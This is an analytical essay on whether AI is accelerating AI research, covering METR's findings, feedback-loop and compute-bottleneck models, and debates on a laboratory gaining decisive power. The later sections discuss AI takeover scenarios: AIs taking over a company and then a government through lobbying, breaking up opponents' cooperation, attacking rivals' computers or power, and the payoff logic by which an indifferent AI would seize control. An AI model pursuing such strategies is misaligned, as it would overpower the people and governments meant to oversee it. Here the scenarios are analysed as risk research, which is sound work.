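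In one experiment Claude also chose the steps for a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, where a laboratory would need it to work.

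In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. A post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, proposes reading such a claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all their AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post describes that much help from AI as very unlikely. METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in a May 2026 review, partly because people find it hard to estimate their own speed-up accurately.

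Anthropic reports that AI completes 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, but this also leaves much of the acceleration unexplained. Suppose the figure is a share of working time, and that AI does this part instantly but gives no help with the rest. Research would then take 74 percent as long as before, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from tasks that people still supervise closely.

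### What would show that the gains compound

A doubled pace of progress may be a one-time increase or the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The table shows three ways progress could average twice its old rate over a year. In the second and third rows, the pace starts at the old rate, defined as 1.

| Path | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Year's average | Next year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
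| One step up | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Steady rise | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Compounding rise | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

If the three paths continue, the next year would bring two, four and seven years of progress at the old rate, respectively. METR's interval for the average alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so we can't use the scores to distinguish the second path from the third.

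METR's data give some evidence against a single jump in ability. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at its old pace. METR's data also include unreleased models, which don't fit that account. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. Some of the measured factor of 1.9 may therefore come from one unusually good model.

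Another objection is that AI may not have caused the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The coding agents of the time were too weak to explain the change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor more than a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was only then getting the full benefit of the method used to train such reasoning models. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't rule this explanation out.

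Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. They define an intelligence explosion separately, as ability reaching infinity in finite time. In their models, whether an acceleration is self-sustaining depends on the strength of the feedback, which they calculate from how strongly each quantity in the loop affects the next. Fully automating AI research would not necessarily be enough, although some writers assume it would.

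A feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development can double the pace of progress even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose new chips and staff alone would raise ability by 10 points a year, and each point gained improves research enough to add another half a point. The 10 points then add 5 more, those add 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. Progress is twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating, and it would slow down if the laboratory stopped adding chips and staff. The loop's reproduction number, meaning how many further points each point adds, is 0.5, and a self-sustaining acceleration needs at least 1.

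METR's best guess fits this weaker kind of loop. If AI raised the pace to 1.7 times the old rate, and the effect has fully built up, each point leads to about 0.4 more. However, the effect builds up over several rounds of improvement, so a stronger loop could also have reached 1.7 by October, with more acceleration to come. Anthropic hasn't run the test that the definition calls for, which is to stop adding chips and staff and see whether progress keeps speeding up.

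METR staff who worked on the economics paper consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They list possible bottlenecks in data, experiments and the computing power for training and running models, and add that AI might become good at research without improving as much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

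### Do chips hold research back?

A laboratory with ten times as much research labour still has to run its experiments on the chips it has. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. They describe research with this equation:

dA/dt = θAᵠF(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, K the computing power it uses for research, and L the labour of its human and AI researchers. F combines K and L into research effort. θ measures productivity, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. φ measures how progress so far affects the next advance, which is not what φ means in Ord's equation.

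The elasticity of substitution in F measures how easily labour and chips can replace each other. Above 1, labour can largely make up for scarce chips, for example because researchers design their experiments more carefully. Below 1, a shortage of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are. In the table, chips stay fixed and have the same weight as labour at the start. The last column gives the labour needed to triple research effort.

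| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Labour needed to triple effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 5.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | Impossible |
| 0 | No change | No change | Impossible |

If the elasticity is above 1 and AI can do all the work of researchers, better algorithms alone can lead to explosive growth when φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires φ alone to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers working at a constant rate could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

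The data cover wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total. The price of computing fell steeply relative to wages, and the laboratories responded by spending a larger share of their money on computing. This suggests that computing can replace researchers quite easily, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

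But the leading models were growing, so experiments close to their size became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value in the bottom row of the table.

The second estimate rests on weaker data. The only available figure for how laboratories divided their computing came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

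METR's findings are another reason to doubt an elasticity near 0. If extra labour were useless without extra chips, AI could hardly have caused most of the acceleration at a company whose training compute was growing no faster than before. This argument assumes METR is right about the cause. It also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, since an elasticity of 0.5 would still allow effort to nearly double.

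### Superintelligence within a year?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's report is the most important news about AI risk in the past two years or so. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Cotra starts by observing that if the pace of overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two.

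Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each used to supply half the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed.

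Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Labour then has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly ten, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times from their internal models.

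Each step is reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if algorithms used to supply 80 percent of progress, they need to improve only 2.25 times as fast, which squares to about five. A higher elasticity would lower the figure further. The staff reports have the same weakness as the earlier surveys.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A tenfold gain in labour doesn't by itself establish that it compounds. In dprkay's reading of METR's chart, AECI is rising by about 29 points a year. If the whole tenfold gain came in the past year, that is about 8 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15 percent per point on Epoch's index, or nearly sixtyfold over 29 points. The two indices may not match exactly and the threshold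 is a loose estimate, but even Cotra's large speed-up falls well short of it.

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the shortfall is much larger. Naam wrote in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent per point would need to be only about 1.7 times as high. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra agrees that ideas get harder to find, and differs from Naam mainly on whether AI's contribution grows fast enough to outweigh this.

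Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in the data available in September, but METR has since reported one. If the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, as Naam estimated, it would speed up progress by 11 to 25 percent. METR's best guess for AI's contribution is about 70 percent. But if the estimate that includes all developers' models is right, and AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, its contribution is about 32 percent, not far above Naam's range. METR's report therefore suggests that the loop is stronger than Naam thought, but the conclusion that it can't yet sustain itself is still fairly well supported.

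Several people who follow the subject closely had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even if this happens, the gains may not compound, because a fully automated laboratory can still run short of chips or easy ideas.

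### How researchers divide

AI researchers disagreed about this before METR published anything. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most expected AI to move from helping programmers, to handling parts of research, to running whole research projects. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the unpublished evidence, but they have careers and often money invested in the success of AI.

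Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They probably worry more than the field as a whole. The interviewers looked for people who had published on self-improvement or related subjects and found others through personal contacts, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part.

Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that selling such a system would help competitors. Ten people mentioned limited computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a laboratory would lose money by renting the same chips to customers for much less. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews as a reason to keep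 selling. A startup founder said that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors.

### Does a faster laboratory pull away?

METR's assessment covers one company, so it can't show whether Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors. Suppose a rival starts three months behind and continues at the old pace while Anthropic moves twice as fast. After a year, the gap has grown from three to fifteen months of progress at the old pace. If the rival has also doubled its pace, it is still three months behind by the calendar, but those three months now contain twice as much progress.

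In nostalgebraist's account, something like this has already happened, with OpenAI as the faster laboratory. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and passed the others, and for a while its models alone determined how fast the frontier advanced. That lead did not stop Anthropic's rate of improvement from later doubling too. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, and did so again after both had, so it caught up and took the lead.

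This account relies on public scores, which are weak evidence about what happens inside the laboratories because they cover only released models. A laboratory that kept its best research system private could be increasing its lead while its products scored about the same as everyone else's. To measure that, outsiders would need to know when each company's internal models first reached the same scores. If Anthropic's speed-up were widening its lead, its rivals would take longer to match each new score than they took to match the previous one.

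## When a technical lead becomes decisive power

If a laboratory's rivals took longer and longer to match its scores, the laboratory would be pulling ahead in AI, but it would not yet have power over anyone. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would need AI that excels at work outside AI research, such as designing weapons, breaking into computers, making money or persuading officials. It would then have to turn those abilities into weapons, factories, wealth or influence before its rivals caught up or a government stopped it.

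Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes how AI could strengthen a state's existing army and economy. If AI does most of the work, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run, as it now depends on its workforce. AI might also produce drone swarms or cyber weapons good enough to decide a war.

A company has much further to go. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's views on the subject. One estimate in that discussion was that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A laboratory that starts with $50 billion would still need a 200-fold increase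 to reach the same level, $10 trillion.

A reader objected that the team could aim at a smaller target than the whole economy, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere, or could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes soldiers and equipment. He thought it much more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would steal the world's resources and get away with it. His main exception was a sudden change in which resources are valuable. If AI research abruptly became the most important resource, a company that had held 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent.

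### How long the takeoff lasts

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. If the takeoff is much shorter than the gap, the first project finishes before the second one starts. If it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time, and none gets far enough ahead to overpower the others.

Bostrom considers a case in between, in which a takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the leader. Each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and then three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The table keeps these proportions for a shorter and a longer takeoff. The last column is based on the assumption that a takeoff makes an AI 1,000 times as capable, at a steady exponential rate.

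| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's ability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | About five months from starting | At least 1,000 |
| One year | Halfway through, three months short of the crossover | 32 |
| Ten years | Six months from finishing, two years past the crossover | 1.4 |

In the one-year case the two projects' takeoffs overlap for six months, yet Bostrom concludes that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors. If the takeoff started slowly and finished fast, the leader's margin would be even larger than the 32 in the table.

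Bostrom expects the leader to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor, based on gaps in Cold War technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and a fusion bomb about 36 months after. The gap was about 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, about four months for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for putting a person in space. A one-month lead would be enough to produce a single winner if the takeoff lasted four weeks. If it lasted ten years, a competitor 60 months behind would already be halfway through its own takeoff when the leader finished.

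In 2026, open models lag closed models by an average of four months, which is near the short end of that range. In Bostrom's one-year takeoff, a developer four months behind would still be a month short of the crossover when the leader completed the takeoff. A short lag is therefore reassuring only if the takeoff lasts much longer than a year.

The follower's delay may also change over time. Bostrom warns that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer benefit from copying the leader. The leader's methods may not work on the follower's older systems, and the leader might sabotage its rivals. Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast. This argument makes a growing gap less likely in the first nine months of Bostrom's example, but it barely applies to the last three.

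### Could a slow takeoff have a single winner?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one faction could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a slow takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he restated the argument and explained what was wrong with it.

For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology probably wasn't enough to dominate the world, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly was. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, the lead required should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common today. By this argument, a project that had such a lead at the start of the takeoff and kept it for a few years could become able to take over the world.

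The mistake was to assume that a lead in time stays about as easy to keep when progress speeds up. If the leader has 30 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 10 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts gaining 100 a year, those 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the car in front stays three seconds ahead. If the leading project instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

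A reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. In that case, faster progress doesn't change how many secret ideas the leader needs. If a 30-year lead was decisive when rivals gained ten ideas a year, the leader needs 300 secret ideas, so a leader with 30 needs 270 more. The table shows how long it would take to find the rest, assuming the leader keeps every discovery secret, its rivals publish all of theirs, and nobody steals or rediscovers the leader's ideas.

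| Leader's share of the world's new ideas | World finds 100 a year | World finds 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |

Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. On these numbers, that is plausible at the faster rate but not at the slower one. He also agreed with a reader that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as the technology, which would help a leader keep more of its discoveries to itself.

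Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he expected a company to take over the United States government from within, not go to war with it. He thought it would do this through lobbying and activism that its technology made more effective, probably after AIs had taken over the company.

### Factories, electricity and experiments

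An AI may have an excellent design for a weapon long before anybody can build one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* rejects the idea of a takeoff in days or hours because scientific and engineering projects don't run on such short timescales. The objection applies even more strongly to power stations and chip factories, which take years to build. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports on a September 2026 white paper by a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. The white paper describes a scenario in which a year's advances take only weeks, but it lists scarce computing power and slow training runs among the things that could prevent this.

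People who expect an AI to get around these limits argue that it could break into other people's computers, rent existing factories, hire contractors, and plan so carefully that it needed few experiments. This argument is strong for cyberattacks, because software spreads without new factories. It is weaker as an explanation of how the AI would stay in power, because an AI that shut down its rivals' electricity and chip production might also cut off its own supplies, and building replacements would take time.

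Hanson doubted that even highly automated producers would become self-sufficient. In comments that he and Yudkowsky reprint, he suggested that each group might automate a different part of production and trade with the others. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does nearly all its own calculations, even though sending data to specialized machines elsewhere would be cheap. He admitted that this proved nothing about factories. Making a computer is also far from local, since its parts come from suppliers all over the world.

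### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its advantage comes partly from machines that others can buy and partly from what thousands of its engineers know about running them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and hard to put into words. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first factory in Arizona, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan. If TSMC finds it hard to move its own skills to a new site, an outsider with stolen plans would presumably find it much harder.

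An AI that understood chip-making much better than people do might not need the engineers' accumulated tricks, just as, in Yudkowsky's comparison, chemists no longer needed the alchemists' lists. It could also learn from the factory's sensor records, or pay the engineers to keep working. But an advanced chip takes about three months to pass through a factory, so an AI that had to learn by changing the process and looking at the finished chips would get only about four rounds a year, even if it tested many changes in each round.

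A leader doesn't need this knowledge as long as TSMC keeps selling to it. The obstacle matters most for a program or company that tries to overpower the countries that supply it, and less for a state whose allies make the chips.

### Rivals who join forces

Other developers could respond to a leader by pooling their research, which can make gains compound even when no member's gains would do so alone, but they would first need to trust each other. During the Second World War, the United States shared the atomic bomb project with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, another ally. When President Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union in 1986, Gorbachev didn't believe him because the United States wouldn't even share its technology for milking cows.

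A leader might exploit this distrust. Another reader in Grace's discussion thought an AI would try to break up cooperation among its opponents, as the Italian mafia weakens the police by attacking the people who hold an investigation together. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a common example of a small force defeating a much larger one. Critics point out that the Spaniards had many local allies and that European diseases killed much of the population. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would look for allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge.

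The conquests of the Aztecs and Incas show that a small group can win without matching its opponents' numbers or wealth. However, those empires had no warning, while governments and laboratories have discussed an AI takeover for years.

### Governments that step in

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology in the hands of a private company. Bostrom also expects governments to nationalize a project they believe is close to takeoff, and thinks a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign project. A laboratory is an easy target for its own government because its staff and data centres are at known addresses and it can't hide its electricity use.

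Governments might still act too late. Bostrom thinks intelligence agencies could miss the signs, or political leaders could ignore their warnings. It took several prominent physicists, and a letter from Einstein, to get the American government interested in an atomic bomb. Kokotajlo suggests that a company might also influence its government enough to prevent intervention.

Even a successful government intervention might not prevent a decisive strategic advantage, because the state would then have both the laboratory's lead and its own army. Shulman thought that a state in this position could disarm the world's dictatorships and create a singleton. Government intervention is therefore a serious obstacle for a company, but it could make a state more likely to become the lone winner.

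### Having the power and using it

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom suggests it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one by building more bombs and threatening to use them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a threat or a first strike. In 1946, the US government instead proposed that an international agency control nuclear technology, with no country able to veto penalties for cheating. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

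One reader in Grace's discussion doubted that the monopoly was decisive. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have crippled it. A country can therefore have a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon but too few of them to win.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people might decline to use such an advantage but an AI might use it. Few governments would risk all their territory for a 50% chance of doubling it, but an AI might value each further gain as much as the last. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of those 60 could then exclude the other 25. A single AI doesn't have this problem, although many copies of it might if their goals differed.

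### Does expecting a race create one?

Hanson warned in his 2008 post *Total Tech Wars* that if people believe the first to develop advanced AI will take over, they may start to act as if they were at war. He wrote that people can treat any new technology as a fight between winners and losers, and that anyone who believes the other side wants total victory will refuse to share, tolerate little dissent at home and put everything into winning. In his view, a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. He added that governments have wasted a great deal on technology races because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

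Yudkowsky objected to the word "war". He thought the technology determined whether there would be a single winner, whatever people expected. He described three possibilities. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody could dominate, even without sharing. It might be steeper, so that one developer would pull ahead if nobody shared but not if everyone did. Or its jumps might be so large that one developer could take over even after years of sharing. He thought expectations could be self-fulfilling only in the second case, and that AI belonged in the third.

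A simple game shows the difference. Two laboratories each decide whether to share their advances. The table gives one laboratory's gains, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory shares | 10 | 1 |
| Laboratory keeps secrets | 8 | 4 |

A laboratory does better by matching its rival, whether the rival shares or keeps secrets. With these numbers, it should share only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to share. Talk of a winner-take-all race could push both laboratories' estimates below 60 percent and so start the race, as Hanson feared. If a laboratory could take over the world by keeping secrets while its rival shares, and its payoff for doing so rises from 8 to 1,000, secrecy is better whatever the rival does. Yudkowsky used similar numbers, 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking over the universe,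 to explain why an AI with no concern for people would choose to take over.

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky added that an agent able to take over would not have to kill or starve anyone. He was more afraid of a future with no central authority, in which many powerful agents spent most of their resources defending themselves and nobody could stop the cruellest of them. If no AI could take over by improving quickly, he would have wanted people to create a singleton by agreement, perhaps under a constitution with majority rule.

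Hanson was willing to consider a singleton but wary of the war it might take to create one. He told Yudkowsky that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded like a declaration of war. Even if the AI couldn't take over, he said, people might believe the announcement and respond with force. Yudkowsky replied that he had not attacked anybody and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket.

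Hanson's warning holds even if Yudkowsky is right about the technology, because a race could still make developers less careful. But calling for peace doesn't change the 1,000 in the game to an 8. In 2026, leading laboratories are a few months ahead of their rivals, who often make the same discoveries. This looks more like Yudkowsky's middle case, but we can't infer from it whether a large jump lies ahead.

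### Amodei's durable advantage

The idea that a lead in AI could become permanent has since entered the debate about China. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He saw "at least the possibility" that they could turn this temporary lead into a durable advantage, because AI can help make better AI.

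Amodei was comparing groups of states and expected several American companies to have the chips, so his claim was not about a lone laboratory. He also wrote that it was unclear whether the lead would last. He thought that if China did get the chips, it might pull ahead militarily even with AI only as good as America's, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base.

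The claim depends on the leader putting a physical obstacle in its rival's way. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei argued that smugglers might hide purchases that large but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. Limiting a rival's chips is a better basis for a durable lead than keeping algorithms secret, though a rival with fewer chips can still save much of the cost by following closely behind the leader. In 2026 Chinese developers were still only months behind on the published tests.

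Leopold Aschenbrenner is more confident than Amodei. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he states that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing China combines several claims that need separate support, the first being that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Someone could accept that claim and still think racing is a poor response.

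### Proposals to prevent a runaway lead

By late 2026 Amodei was calling for limits on how quickly AI companies, including his own, could improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for new laws and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

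A compulsory wait before each round of improvement limits how quickly a laboratory can improve its system. A laboratory whose rounds took five days would complete 18 in three months without a wait. With a 14-day wait before each round, it would complete four, and with a 90-day wait, it would not finish one. A three-month lead would therefore give much less advantage, provided that every leading developer had to wait. If only the leader had to wait, its rivals would catch up, and one of them might take its place.

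Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company proposing the slowdown was also winning the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Outside checks would partly address that concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists audits among Amodei's principles, as well as evaluators who work inside the laboratories with the same kind of access as employees.

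Developers also need a measure of progress they can agree on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training, so a laboratory could stay under the limit and still make its model much better at research.

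In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting computing power instead. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, auditors would check, and no company could use more than 15 percent of its computing power to make its AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

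An American slowdown could in principle hand the lead to China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that it would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. But it would slow only the progress they take from American companies. To keep the rest of their progress from giving China the lead, both countries would have to slow down, and each would need a way to check on the other. Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, is among those proposing this. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed a plan for the United States and China to be so open about their AI research that neither would have to race for fear of what the other was hiding.
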